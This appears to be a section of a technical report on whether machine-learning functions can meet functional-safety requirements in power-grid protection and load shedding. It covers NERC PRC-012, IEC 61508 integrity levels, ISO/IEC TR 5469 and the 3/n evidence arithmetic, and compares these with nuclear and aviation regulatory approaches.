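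The working group sees the two existing applications as clear evidence that the technology can solve practical problems, but says widespread use is at a very early stage. In a PAC World article drawn from the report and sharing its title, the group also argues against replacing proven methods without a clear justification. A conventional relay is already a classifier, since it compares a computed quantity, such as impedance, with a threshold. If a learned model uses the same quantities, it is unclear why it should succeed where conventional relays have failed. If it uses abstract quantities with no visible link to the physics, engineers have little reason to expect it to work outside its training data.

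This argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to replace a working relay, but it does not show that learned relays would perform worse. The group accepts that algorithms can extract more from large data sets than people can, and sees a role for them where physical models are imprecise or missing, as with the high-frequency signals from arcing faults. A Norwegian project avoids the burden of proof by keeping the older method. Its deep neural network estimates a fault's location very quickly and serves as a redundancy tool beside impedance calculations, according to Villasanti, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC D2*.

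### Choosing settings offline

Relay settings are an attractive first use for AI because people often get them wrong. Incorrect settings caused 17 of the 53 western misoperations, more than anything else did. Ndusorouwa notes that the research institute EPRI is studying an AI tool that reads a substation's wiring diagram and develops relay settings. A NERC working group has also started a short paper on AI in protection.

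Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) use AI-chosen protection settings as the case study in their CIGRE paper *Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Grid Control*. They divide a project into requirement specification, offline development and supervised online operation, and set criteria for moving from one stage to the next. A project that fails a criterion therefore stops before the tool can affect the network.

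A utility might not start developing a settings tool until it had listed the network layouts to cover, the time allowed for clearing each fault and the cases in which the tool must decline to answer. It might not put the tool online until the settings had passed tests on every simulated fault, including faults on layouts withheld from training, and engineers had tested them on a physical relay. During supervised operation, an engineer would have to approve each change, and the utility would return the tool to development after a set number of rejected proposals. The IEEE group's acceptance criteria similarly include gradual introduction, tests of the main risk scenarios and redundancy in case the AI fails.

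Such tests are feasible because the tool outputs only eight numbers, a reach and a time delay for each of four zones. An engineer can compare them with the old settings and simulate, say, four types of fault at 20 points on the line, with five fault resistances and 50 network layouts. That makes 20,000 cases, each with a known correct response. When a real fault occurs, the relay applies a familiar algorithm to settings that people have checked, without involving the AI. If a neural network made the trip decision instead, its input would be the raw measurements of a fault that nobody had seen before, and no one could check its decision before the breaker opened.

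Offline testing also has weaknesses. An Australian paper summarised by Kezunovic, Short and Wright (2026), in *Special Report for SC B5 (Protection and Automation)*, found that desktop studies with relay models can reveal likely coordination problems but may not show how the actual relay will perform, largely because manufacturers keep their algorithms secret. This is a good reason to test the physical device. Wrong settings will also pass if the tool misreads a wiring diagram and the utility builds its simulation from the same reading, so the check needs a network model from a separate source.

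The advantage also shrinks as settings change more often. Kezunovic and colleagues list 13 papers on adjusting settings or schemes in real time, which appeals to engineers because solar and wind plants make fault currents vary. A tool that issued new settings every five minutes would leave no time for 20,000 simulations and a bench test. Engineers could instead prepare ten groups of settings and let the tool choose among them. With ten typical network conditions, they would have only 100 pairings of group and condition to study, including the mismatched ones, and could block any that proved dangerous.

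### Applying PRC-012 to a learned function

PRC-012 does not prohibit a learned function in a remedial action scheme. The guidance accepts anything from a few wired contacts to complex logic on a personal computer. It also allows communications with unpredictable timing if the owner discusses their performance.

Outside review before service and the duty to correct deficiencies would apply unchanged to a scheme that uses a neural network. The study of inadvertent operation would also work well, because planners can test whether the grid survives an unwanted action without knowing why the scheme took it. If the neural network can trip only four particular generators, there are 15 possible combinations of trips, and planners can simulate them all under a range of conditions. A separate device that blocked any other command would limit false operations to the combinations planners had studied.

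That limit protects only against unwanted action. If the neural network does nothing when a line fails, the owner needs something else to act, probably a conventional scheme. The standard's failure tests also concern broken components, but a neural network can work as built and still produce a wrong output, so reviewers would have to count that as a failure too. If a conventional backup had to cover every such failure, the owner would have to explain what the neural network added, which might be a smaller or better-placed cut in generation.

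Two of the later steps depend on logic that people can read and list in full. The analysis after each operation checks whether the scheme responded as designed. For the power station, the design specifies the correct response to a lost line. Replaying the event through a neural network would show only that the network ran as built, so the owner would need a separate written requirement to judge the output against.

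Functional testing has a similar problem. A tester can try all 16 combinations of inputs to a scheme that monitors three lines and can be armed or disarmed. A neural network that reads 20 measurements has 10²⁰ combinations, even if each measurement has only ten levels. Engineers could still test its sensors, communications and breakers in the usual way, but they would have to check the network itself on a sample of inputs, unless a mathematical proof covered whole ranges of inputs at once.

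The rules on changes would need the most care. Adding a third line to the scheme requires a new review, but lowering an arming threshold from 500 MW to 450 MW or correcting an existing error in the logic does not. Retraining a neural network could pass as correcting an error, but it can alter the response to any input, whereas an engineer who corrects one written condition can show that the others are unchanged. Unless the reliability coordinator treated each retraining as a functional modification, an owner could put a substantially different scheme into service without review. A full review each time could take four months, which would rule out frequent retraining.

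## IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469: functional-safety rules applied to machine learning

North American rules require the owner of a remedial action scheme to show that the network survives a failed component, but they set no limit on how often the scheme may fail. Process plants, railways and machine builders work to numerical limits from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition, IEC (2010), replaced the first edition of 1998. Its limits indicate how much evidence a learned safety function would need, which is more than service experience alone could supply within any useful time.

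### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Engineers start with the equipment under control, which may be one machine or a whole system. They list its hazards, estimate how often each would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and decide what frequency is tolerable. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or the environment. The gap between the estimated and the tolerable frequency is the risk reduction they need. They try first to design the hazard out, then add protective functions, and rely on warnings to users last.

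For example, a small island network might lose a large generator about twice a year, and each loss would black out the island without a quick response. Suppose the network company decides that it can tolerate one such blackout in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. Emergency load shedding, which disconnects some customers to restore the balance, may then fail in 1 in 1,000 events (0.002 / 2). The company can also divide the task. If fast batteries deal with nine losses in ten, load shedding has to operate only once in five years and may fail 1 time in 100.

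IEC 61508 grades such targets in four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Function used on demand: probability of a dangerous failure each time | Function used continuously or often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Strictly, the 2010 edition uses the on-demand column only for functions that operate no more than once a year. The island's tolerable rate of 0.002 failures a year equals 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2 in the per-hour column.

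Nobody may claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system of any complexity. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 1 of the next edition, keeps these limits because they are the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The draft does not say which safety integrity level (SIL) a particular function needs, so a grid company would have to justify its own choice. The SIL then determines which safety measures the engineers must apply, although different combinations of measures can satisfy the same SIL, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains.

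### Random and systematic faults

A random hardware fault, such as a corroded contact or a dead chip, occurs at an unpredictable moment but at a fairly steady rate across many copies of the same part, so engineers can measure that rate. If a part fails dangerously λ times per hour, and a test every T hours is the only way to detect the failure, the part is out of action on average for a fraction λT/2 of the time. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and a yearly test, the fraction is 0.0044, within the range for SIL 2. A monthly test lowers it to 0.0004, within the range for SIL 3. A manufacturer can support this value of λ with three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which 1,000 relays accumulate in about four months.

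Systematic faults are mistakes in design, software or procedures. They cause a failure whenever certain conditions arise, and only a change to the design or procedure removes them. Every copy has the same fault, so spare equipment offers little protection. In 2003, for example, a backup server did not restore FirstEnergy's alarm program.

According to the 2025 draft, nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures. A company may still claim the target figure for a function once it has met all the standard's requirements, including techniques for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. A SIL 3 rating for software therefore means that its developers followed a demanding process, not that anyone has counted its failures over thousands of runs.

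Almost all errors in a neural network with fixed weights are systematic, because the same input produces the same wrong output in every copy. The process in IEC 61508 suits such a network poorly. Engineers normally write a specification, build each requirement into the code and test it separately. In machine learning, training data replace most of the specification. Adding data to correct one dangerous behaviour can also change the network's response to other hazards, so engineers cannot test each correction in isolation.

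*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above. Its reasons include the difficulty of showing that such software meets its specification, behaves predictably and can be tested. The relevant entry covers only AI used for "fault correction", and developers may use a technique that the standard does not recommend if they justify it. The 2010 edition therefore does not ban machine learning, but it gives assessors no method for accepting it.

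### How many trials without a failure

Counting failures, with the 3/n rule, is the obvious alternative to judging the process. To derive the rule, suppose that a function fails with probability p each time it operates and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true probability is below p, an engineer needs enough successes that a function as bad as p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing them:

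(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

For the island's load shedding, p is 1 in 1,000 and n is about 3,000. At two events a year, the company would need 1,500 years of service without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials, or 2,370 years. Even 50 percent confidence would take about 350 years without a failure. A company with a perfect record over 20 years has 40 successes, which support a claimed failure probability of about 7 percent, within SIL 1.

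Sharing the task with batteries does not shorten the time needed to collect enough successes. Load shedding would then need only 300, but at one event every five years these would still take 1,500 years. However the task is divided, the time needed is three times the tolerable interval between accidents.

The same reasoning applies to a function that works continuously. If it fails λ times per hour, the chance of running T hours without failing is e^(−λT), and 95 percent confidence requires T of about 3/λ. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore requires 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. A thousand identical controllers would reach that total in about three and a half years, but controllers on one network are exposed to the same storms and heatwaves, so their hours are not independent. Each retraining would also restart the count, and a load-shedding model retrained every month would, on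 average, be used in one real event for every six versions.

### When simulated trials count

A computer that takes 30 seconds to simulate the loss of a generator can produce 3,000 trials in 25 hours. Simulated trials support the 3/p calculation only under these conditions:

- Engineers draw the events at random, in the proportions in which real ones occur. A collection of hand-picked stress tests is good for finding faults but gives no failure rate, unless the engineers weight each case by its real frequency.
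- The developers have not used the events for training or tuning. If they change the function after a failed trial, they need a new set of events and a new count.
- The trials include the sensors, communications and circuit breakers, or the engineers account for their failures separately.
- The simulator almost never passes an action that would fail on the real network.

The last condition is by far the hardest to establish. Let q be the share of real events in which the function would fail but the simulator would show success. The real failure probability is then at most the simulated one plus q. If 6,000 simulated successes show that the simulated failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, the company can claim 1 in 1,000 only if q is also below 1 in 2,000. Establishing that by comparing the simulator with real events would require 6,000 real events, or 3,000 years of service.

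Engineers therefore have to justify the simulator by physics and by tests of its parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is the main international guide to AI in functional safety. The full text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), recommends that before relying on a simulator, engineers assess whether it suits the purpose, whether its tests can reveal faults, whether its code and mathematics are correct, and whether its results match reality. Physical tests cover far fewer cases, but they can expose effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, also value them for revealing problems nobody had thought to simulate.

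Power engineers have an advantage here because the laws that govern circuits are well established, but they know much less about the settings of equipment that other companies own. A simulator that assumed the required overvoltage settings would have shown some of the Spanish plants that tripped in the 2025 blackout still running. Three thousand simulated generator losses at normal voltage would not have shown how load shedding would perform during that blackout.

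### How TR 5469 sorts AI systems

TR 5469 describes three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, such as a neural network that decides how much load to shed on a grid. It can also control equipment that a conventional safety function protects. For example, ordinary relays could protect a network dispatched by a machine-learning system. Finally, developers can use AI to design a safety function, for example with a tool that develops relay settings.

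ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts systems by technology class and by role. In class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology, as with a simple linear model whose coefficients an engineer has chosen and can check. In class II, existing standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In class III, no adequate set of methods is known. Deep-learning models usually belong in class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be class I.

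The roles, or usage levels, run from A1 to D. The grid examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions automatically | Chooses how much load to shed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make its decisions | Checks a relay's sensors for faults |
| B1 | Used in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Writes the logic of a load-shedding scheme |
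| B2 | Used in development, without automated decisions | Suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | Forecasts how much reserve to buy |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Drafts maintenance reports on an isolated computer |

Existing methods of risk reduction are enough for class I at any level and for any class at level D. Class II systems at levels A1 to C must also meet further requirements. TR 5469 gives no method for making class III systems at those levels safe enough. Because this includes level C, a company with a complex reserve forecast would have to show that additional methods can make it safe enough, even though the forecast never disconnects anyone.

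Level C matters more on a grid than its indirect role suggests. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If a learned dispatcher on the island ran the generators with smaller reserves, so that load shedding had to operate ten times a year instead of twice, the expected interval between blackouts would fall from 500 years to 100, even though the load shedding itself was as reliable as before. Any system that influences power flows or reserves can have this effect, so running it on a separate computer behind a firewall is not enough to put it in level D.

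KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* criticised the draft classification for ignoring the risk of the whole system and its application. KAN represents occupational safety interests in German standards work. The objection is sound if a company uses the classification alone, because a function that can disconnect a village and one that can disconnect a capital would both have usage level A1. The published TR 5469 presents the classification as an example to use alongside the risk assessment that sets the SIL, so the two functions could still have very different SIL targets.

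### From training data to acceptance criteria

For technology that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they need, break them down into topics, choose methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria for the results. The criteria must then fit together in one overall argument, which may be a safety case.

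For learned load shedding, the data might need to cover the events in the hazard analysis. If the analysis includes the loss of two generators on a sunny day with little spinning mass, the developers would check that the test data contain enough such events for the intended failure rate, and that the events vary in season and in which generators remain. In the knowledge stage, they might require a second model trained on a different sample to make nearly the same decisions. In the output stage, they might require an answer within 50 milliseconds and the same choice when meter readings change by no more than their normal error.

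The hazard analysis thus partly replaces the missing specification, but only for identified hazards. TR 5469 also warns that a single metric can hide safety problems. Engineers can use the three stages to find where an error arose. They need more data if a type of event is missing, but different training if the model mishandles events that are well represented in its data.

### Supervision, backup and frozen models

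TR 5469 favours an architecture that can tolerate failures over improvements to the AI alone. It describes three arrangements that engineers can combine. A monitor can switch to a simpler conventional function when it detects a problem. A supervision function can restrict the AI to actions known to be safe. Several models can vote. For voting, Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware for each model, so that the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

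If the island lost a 600 MW generator, load shedding would normally disconnect a fixed list of districts. A learned function could choose the districts instead, perhaps to spare those where many people are working in the heat. The supervision function would accept its choice only if the total load to be disconnected was between 570 and 660 MW, the choice included no hospital and it arrived within 50 milliseconds. Otherwise the fixed list would apply. These checks consist of a sum, a list and a timer, so engineers could specify and test them like any other safety software.

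The checks reject only actions that fall outside their definition of acceptable. A choice of 600 MW concentrated in one district could pass them all and still push the local voltage too high, so the engineers would also need a voltage check. TR 5469 points out that if the limits are tight, the AI may merely reproduce its limiter's behaviour and add no benefit.

A learned monitor, by contrast, still needs evidence that it works. Suppose the AI chooses badly in 1 event in 100 and the monitor misses 1 bad choice in 100, so that 1 event in 10,000 goes wrong. To show that the monitor is this good, engineers need to see it catch 300 real bad choices in a row. Collecting those would take 30,000 events, the same number needed to test the whole system directly for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers could test the monitor on artificial bad choices, but the result would count only if these resembled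 the real ones. The simple checks save effort because engineers can verify their logic without waiting for the AI to make mistakes.

A human supervisor may not reduce the risk enough either, and TR 5469 notes that a supervisor can add new risks. In its example, a driver who does not see black ice wonders why the automated car is going so slowly and takes over.

TR 5469 warns that when a model continues to learn in service, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the earlier evidence of safety. Learning from everyday operation can also bias a model towards common conditions and away from rare but critical ones. A load-shedding model that learned from 363 quiet days and two emergencies a year would be especially exposed to this bias. The classification table therefore limits levels A1 to C to learning during development and allows learning in service only at level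 D. Engineers may still retrain a model offline, but they then have to validate it as a new model.

### The rules in preparation

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, consists of technical specifications and will contain requirements. The series began as a single-document project, which ISO/IEC deleted on May 6, 2024, registering the first of three replacement parts the same day. Part 1 covers requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to ISO/IEC, the vote on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026, so at least that part was still some way from publication.

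The TS 22440 series covers the same three uses as TR 5469. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's proposal page for Part 2, says that Part 2 will also consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, says that developers should use the requirements together with the applicable functional-safety standards. Compliance with TS 22440 alone would therefore not qualify a load-shedding function for SIL 2.

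The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Under IEC's 2025 draft, the standard applies directly to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. For class III, it covers only the hardware. This would give developers of learned safety functions a formal route for the first time, but the route for class II is incomplete until TS 22440 is available.

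IEC's listed changes to the software part include requirements for offline software tools and for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. Regression testing matters for retrained models, but it is weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary code, because no one can tell from the change in the weights which old behaviours are at risk. Guidance on data-driven systems moves to its own annex. IEC has also added explanations and examples to the revised annex on "proven in use" evidence. The 1,500 years follow from the arithmetic, so no revision of that annex can reduce them.

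### Defining a safe state for a grid

The safe state in a factory is usually easy to identify. Egawa and Mariani illustrate safety functions with an emergency stop and a protective stop, and TR 5469 mentions switching off the power as a possible backup when AI fails. Disconnection is also a safe state for a faulted power line, but disconnecting the supply to the whole network is often the accident that engineers want to prevent. It can stop home ventilators, water pumps and traffic signals, injuring people far from any grid equipment.

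IEC 61508 does not require the safe state to be "off". The 2025 draft permits fail-safe designs but is not based on them, and a safety function may either bring equipment to a safe state or keep it in one. A grid company could therefore define the safe state as a range of conditions in which frequency and voltage are within limits, no lines are overloaded, and essential customers have power. It would still have to specify which customers may lose power, for how long, and how to weigh the harm to them against that of a wider blackout. A hazard analysis of a machine seldom raises such questions, and engineers at a grid company probably should not settle them alone.

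The action that leads to the safe state also varies, since load shedding could have helped Ohio in 2003 but not Spain in 2025. A safety function for a grid must reliably tell such situations apart and act early enough. TR 5469 similarly states that in systems with inertia, a monitor must switch to the backup while the safe state is still reachable.

A more technical problem is how IEC 61508 counts failures. The SIL figures cover dangerous failures, in which the function does not protect the equipment. The standard normally classes an unnecessary shutdown as a safe failure. A load-shedding function that worked in every real emergency, but also disconnected 600 MW for no reason five times a year, could therefore meet its on-demand target.

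The company can close this gap by treating unnecessary disconnection as a hazard with its own target. The function would then have to disconnect customers in an emergency and leave them connected the rest of the time. The second requirement is continuous, so a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require the 3,400 years of evidence calculated above. The two requirements also conflict, as dependability and security do in a relay. A supervision function that blocked load shedding unless an independent frequency measurement showed a shortage would help prevent unnecessary disconnections, but it would add a component that could block necessary ones.

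### Keeping AI outside the safety function or admitting it

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking gas will spread and displays the result to operators. The model is outside the safety function, which an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides. The designers class their AI as level D, which lets them update the model in service. This is reasonable if the shutdown works regardless of what the operators do, but level C would be more accurate if operators who trusted a wrong prediction could make a shutdown necessary more often.

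The main advantage of this separation is that the safety claim does not depend on the AI. The company can assess the conventional function by familiar methods and does not need to reopen the assessment when the model is retrained. Fixed load-shedding rules are also simple enough for engineers to examine in full. If they already meet the target, replacing them with a learned model requires much more evidence for little gain in safety.

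Separation has a drawback when fixed rules work badly. Load-shedding schemes traditionally disconnect a preset list of local lines. On a sunny day, some of those lines may be sending surplus solar power into the network, and disconnecting them makes the shortage worse. A meter that shows the direction of flow, together with a written rule, would solve this problem without machine learning. Machine learning becomes harder to avoid when the right choice depends on hundreds of measurements at once and engineers cannot write a rule that performs adequately.

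Supporters of admitting a learned function can also point out that the existing function is imperfect. TR 5469 accepts several general criteria for tolerable risk, including GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a learned function has to perform at least as well overall as the one it replaces. Engineers could run both on the same simulated events and study every case in which only one failed. Some simulator errors would affect both functions equally, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than an absolute failure rate. Errors that favour one function would still distort the comparison, for example if the simulator misrepresents a delay in measurements that only the learned function uses.

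A company could also take a middle position and use AI to reduce risk without relying on it for the SIL. TR 5469 places AI in level C when it clearly adds protection and its failure is not critical. For example, a model that warned the island's operators of a thin reserve could reduce how often load shedding had to act. The company would still design load shedding for two events a year, as if the model did not exist. If the warnings failed, the risk would return to a level the company had already accepted, unless operators had started running with smaller reserves because they trusted the model.

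For a learned function at level A1, the company would need to show that no simpler rule was adequate, freeze the model between assessments, and restrict its choices with conventional checks against both missed and unnecessary disconnection. The fixed list would have to be available as a fallback whenever a check failed or the model produced no output. The model would then select which districts on the island lose power, while conventional software would determine whether to shed load and roughly how much.

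## Nuclear plants and aircraft: two strictly regulated sectors

Nuclear and aviation regulators review safety equipment before it enters service, so they have to decide how much evidence a learned component needs. Advisers to Britain's nuclear regulator have concluded that nobody can yet show that such a component is as reliable as conventional software, so they look to the surrounding equipment and people for safety. Europe's aviation regulator is writing rules for assuring the learning process. Grid companies could borrow from both approaches, although a grid, unlike a reactor, cannot be made safe by shutting it down.

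### British nuclear regulation

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site writes a safety case and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses it. The operator must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR judges the case against general safety assessment principles and more detailed guidance. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard, found that the principles were sound but that the guidance needed interpretation and additional reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning.

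The guidance calls for two kinds of evidence about safety software. "Production excellence" means the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. "Independent confidence-building measures" are a separate, thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a follow-up study for the regulator, finds that machine learning weakens both. Good practice for machine learning is still changing, and following it removes fewer faults because reviewers cannot check a model's weights against a design. Independent analysts can prove that the program running the model will not crash, but they can usually examine the model itself only by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs.

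### Why AI is hard to justify

The first difficulty Adelard lists is the lack of a specification. Conventional safety software has a required behaviour for every input, and any departure from it is a failure. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write such requirements, for example for recognising a person in an image. Adelard reasons that if they could state the right output for every input, they could probably write ordinary code instead. Without a specification, they cannot list all the ways the component might fail, so the hazard analysis is incomplete.

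This reasoning applies less to power-system tasks whose right answer is well defined but slow to compute. For example, engineers with enough time can use full simulations to check a neural network that screens possible equipment failures. Adelard accepts a similar exception for AI-generated designs and plans that conventional software can verify before anyone uses them.

AI models are also hard to test, because a model can be right on two similar inputs and wrong on one between them. Testers therefore cannot infer how it behaves between test cases. Reordering the training data alone can change a model significantly, so Adelard expects complete revalidation after any change to the data, algorithm or training process. Real data also contain few examples of plant faults, even though operators depend most on safety functions during faults.

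Adelard calls the problems of specification and testing "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. This expert judgement is based on how the technology works, not on trials measuring how far a particular component falls short. Adelard proposes eleven topics for research, including the limits of testing and how operators can detect AI errors.

### How an operator could still use AI

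The study does not rule out AI. An operator could argue that no output of the AI can cause harm, that other equipment or people will stop harmful outputs, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

If an AI system adjusts a cooling valve and a mechanical stop keeps the valve within a range that engineers have shown to be safe, the plant can tolerate any output from the AI. But as Adelard points out, the plant could tolerate a random number generator too, so the operator must also show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

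An unreliable component can still reduce risk. If an inspector misses 1 crack in 100, an AI checking the same images misses 1 in 10, and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 crack in 1,000. But if inspectors rely on the AI and start missing 1 crack in 10, the pair misses 1 in 100, the same as an inspector did without the AI. The operator would therefore have to test the AI and also measure how inspectors perform with it in place.

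Where AI could cause harm, the safety case depends on how much the system can do on its own. Adelard distinguishes systems that give information, give advice, exercise limited control or have full autonomy. A system with limited control might change one setting within a fixed range while an operator watches. A fully autonomous system could plan long sequences of actions that engineers could not list in advance, so a monitor could often react only after the plant had become unsafe. Adelard recommends first developing assurance methods for systems with no more than limited control.

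Monitors can check a model's inputs, internal state or outputs. Adelard is sceptical of monitors that use the model's own confidence score, because the score comes from the component they are supposed to check. It quotes a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which suggests that AI systems may need alarms for questionable performance and features that show uncertainty. Such alarms would be more trustworthy if they compared the model's output with a physical measurement.

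The three regulators also warn that people may trust an AI system too much, known as automation bias, or distrust it and second-guess it. They suggest safeguards such as traditional software, better training and new procedures. Adelard expects control to pass to a person when a monitor detects a problem, because a conventional system probably could not do the AI's job. Handing control to a person would often be too slow on a grid, but a cruder conventional method may be available, such as a fixed list of districts for load shedding.

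### Recent nuclear trials

British regulators explored AI in a "regulatory sandbox" in 2023, for which Adelard developed example safety, security and environmental cases. In a US trial in March 2026, a team used AI to convert a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a task that normally takes four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The time saved is in drafting, and experts still have to find any errors the conversion introduced.

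The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also revising its AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that officials want inspectors to spend less time on administration and reviewers to find information faster. Neither project put a learned component in control of a reactor.

### Aircraft: failure targets and traceable code

Aviation regulators tie the acceptable failure rate to the severity of the consequences. These are the usual limits for large airliners:

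| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 10⁻³ |

According to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, the strictest target means that engineers do not expect a failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives 0.09 expected failures. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the target in service would take three billion hours without a failure, more than 30 times the fleet's lifetime flying hours.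 The rules also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

Regulators rely on evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software, and they demand more evidence when a failure would be more severe. Developers trace each system requirement to detailed software requirements, then to code and tests. They also trace the code back to the requirements, to find code that serves none. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If an autopilot disconnects when the pilot presses a button or when two sensors disagree, three tests are enough: one with neither condition, one with only the button pressed, and one with only the sensors disagreeing.

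In a typical neural network, a single input runs nearly all the code and uses nearly all the weights. A tester could reach nearly full code coverage with one test and still know almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs. The tester also cannot trace a weight to a single requirement, because each weight affects the response to many inputs.

The conventional process has a good record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports no accidents of modern aircraft caused by a failure to verify software against its specification. It attributes failures to safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Machine learning thus weakens verification, the step that has worked best in aviation, and developers still have to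 do the hazard analysis that has gone wrong in the past.

### The European approach to learned functions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended the traditional process to cover training, which the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning calls learning assurance. Developers set requirements for the data, check the data against them, train the model, freeze it and test it on separate data. They must show that they have found and corrected errors in this process, and that the model works well enough on inputs it has not seen. The aircraft's computer may run a compressed version of the model, so developers must verify that version too.

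All of this evidence applies within a stated operating domain. For software that recognises runways in camera images, the domain might specify the light, visibility, runway markings and angle of approach. If developers divide ten such conditions into five bands each, there are about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) combinations, and 100,000 images can cover only about 1 percent of them. Many combinations never occur, but the developers still have to explain why the model should work on the realistic ones that are missing from the images. Adelard also includes how often conditions occur in its definition of the domain, because models tend to perform best in conditions that were common in training.

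EASA sorts learned functions by how they work with people. At Level 1, the system assists a person by improving the information available or supporting a decision. Level 2, human-AI teaming, has two forms. In cooperation, the simpler form, the system carries out predefined tasks under a person's direction. In collaboration, the person and the system work toward a shared goal and can divide the work differently as the situation changes. By analogy, a tool in a power control room that suggests ways to reconnect lines would be Level 1, and one that carried out the operator's chosen plan would be Level 2.

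Developers need the severity assessment as well as the level, because the levels do not measure danger. Bad advice from a Level 1 system could be catastrophic if the pilot had only two seconds to question it. EASA's framework also covers human factors and ways to reduce the risk that remains after learning assurance.

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal based on this work. It covers Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month public consultation. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA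 may amend the rules for aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes, among others.

### Assuring the whole system

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that work on the model alone can provide enough confidence. Engineers need to understand a critical component almost completely, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this as infeasible for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers understand better. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this aim "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". Adelard's 2021 study reaches much the same conclusion, but Bloomfield co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

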